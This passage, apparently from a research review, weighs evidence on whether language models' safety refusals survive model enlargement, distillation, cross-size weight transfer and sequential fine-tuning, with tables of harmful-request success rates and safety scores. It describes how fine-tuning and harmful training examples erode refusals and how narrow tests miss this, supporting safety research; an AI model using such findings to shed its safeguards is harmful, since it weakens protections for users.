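| SafeLM, 1.7 billion | Safety pretraining, then ordinary safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Distillation on the teacher's text | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Distillation on the student's own text | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.6 | 18.7 |
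| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Distillation on the student's own text | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Distillation on the student's own text | 0.4 | 11.9 |

Nearly all the versions looked very safe before the mathematics training, so a test at that point would not have shown which ones would stay safe. A student distilled on the teacher's text was safe at first but lost its safety as quickly as an ordinary one. Shang and colleagues think distilling on the student's own text works better because the teacher can correct the student after it has started to write something harmful. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training lasts longer when it teaches a model to recover from a harmful start.

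The choice of teacher also mattered. When the teacher had only ordinary safety training, 15.8% of harmful requests succeeded after the student's mathematics training. The durability must therefore have come partly from what SafeLM learned in pretraining.

The advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from nine points in the smallest student to seven and then five in the larger ones. This may be due to tokenization rather than size, because the two Llama students split text into different tokens from the teacher's, which made the probabilities harder to match. Shang and colleagues used only one teacher. They found that the smallest student's advantage disappeared once harmful examples made up a fifth or more of the later training data.

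None of the students received any of the teacher's weights, so this method teaches safety again and doesn't show that safety survives growth. A developer could combine the two approaches by enlarging a safe model, training it on new subjects, and then using the saved original as a teacher on safety prompts. LOIRE does something similar for ordinary text. The original and the enlarged model would use the same tokens, which would avoid the mismatch that affected the Llama students.

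### Moving weights between models of different sizes

A developer might instead try to copy the weights behind a behaviour from a small safe model into an existing large one. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this with safety, but researchers have tried to move knowledge and skills from large models to small ones.

In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) added weights from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 entries, while the smaller has 32 layers and 4,096 entries, so they had to select layers and shrink the matrices. Every direct method they tried damaged the smaller model. One of the better methods lowered its MMLU score from 44.2 to 38.5 and its score on Python problems from 14.1 to 0.6.

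Training a small network to translate the weights before adding them avoided most of the damage and raised the score on mathematics problems from 16.1 to 20.5, but MMLU and Python scores barely changed. Using a source model that was better at programming didn't help either. One of the larger models solved 56.7% of the Python problems, yet the small model still solved only 14.0% after receiving weights from it.

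Tan and colleagues found that the internal representations of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had little in common, particularly in the attention layers. Two separately trained networks can do similar things with quite different weights, so a matrix from one may be meaningless in the other. In a follow-up, *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, a different group (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) trains the target model to match the source model's internal activations instead of moving weights. This is closer to distillation.

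Growth avoids these difficulties because it keeps the small model's weights connected to one another as they were before. A developer who has already trained a large model separately can't expect to copy refusals into it from a small one, which makes growth harder to replace. After long training of all the weights, even a grown model might differ too much from its base model for the old weights to work in it, though none of these studies tested that.

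### The case for survival

There is no direct test, so the arguments rely on indirect evidence. The simplest argument that safety behaviour survives is that function-preserving growth leaves every refusal intact. But the grown model is then in the same position as a fixed-size model about to be fine-tuned, and Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its refusals when it was fine-tuned.

Freezing the old weights is a better reason for optimism. Wei and colleagues enlarged a chat model, froze its old weights, and trained the new ones on billions of tokens of mathematics. The model kept most of its general ability. LLaMA Pro and several other methods have also retained general abilities well. If refusals behaved like those abilities, most would probably survive.

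They may be more fragile, though, as Kim and colleagues' experiment with random noise suggested. A safety score can also drop when the weights behind it stay the same, as it did with Sun and colleagues' frozen safety experts, although harmful examples in the training data contributed to that drop.

Replay is the third reason for optimism, and there is evidence about its effect on safety, though only from models of fixed size. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. The table shows the model's safety score after each subject.

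| Method | Before | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |

Replaying safety examples prevented about two fifths of the total loss, but the score still fell by six to nine points with each subject. A developer who tested the model only after training on medicine might have thought replay was nearly enough. A method designed to protect safety did much better, with a final score of 81.6, and the model learned the new subjects about as well. Replay alone may therefore not be enough for a model that goes through many stages of training.

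Further training doesn't always make a model much less safe. *TRACE* (2023), a set of tests for models that learn several tasks in sequence, includes results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. After training on general tasks, most of the models' answers to safety prompts tied with the original models' answers when judged side by side, even though the trained models were clearly worse at following instructions. *SafeAnchor* reports that models from the same family lost most of their safety after a different sequence of tasks. The difference may come from the tasks or from how safety was measured.

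### The case against survival

Training can change the inputs to the old layers even when their weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues penalise differences between old and new layers to limit this change, but the new layers still affect the output.

An enlarged model could still refuse everything it used to refuse and yet be more dangerous than before. Developers usually enlarge a model to give it new abilities, and its safety training may not cover them. Suppose a small model writes such poor code that its developers never teach it how to handle requests to modify industrial control software. After the model is enlarged and trained on code for months, it might write that software well.

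Whether refusals would extend to the new requests is uncertain. Even before it was enlarged, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on jailbreak prompts than on direct requests, so its coverage already had gaps. In Azarbal and colleagues' toy experiment, examples from one category did little to protect others. But Baines and colleagues found that documents about an AI's principles could at least partly affect behaviour that the later training examples didn't cover.

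This objection also applies to a model of the same size trained from scratch, which would need the same additional safety training. The objection is a reason not to rely on inherited refusals alone, but it doesn't show that growth erases them.

The last objection is that existing tests are too narrow to support confidence. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), which describes how to add tokens to a trained model's vocabulary, warns that this step and continued pretraining in general can do damage that multiple-choice tests miss. Most of the evidence for retention in grown models comes from such tests. A grown model could keep its MMLU score while answering every harmful request, and the tests in *Control LLM* would not detect the problem.

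Tests that detect only explicit refusals can also exaggerate a loss of safety behaviour. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a classifier that detects explicit refusals disagreed with a safety classifier on about a tenth of roughly 91,000 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the safety classifier rated it safe. An enlarged model that learned to deflect harmful requests without explicitly refusing would therefore appear to have lost its refusals, even if its answers were no more harmful than before.
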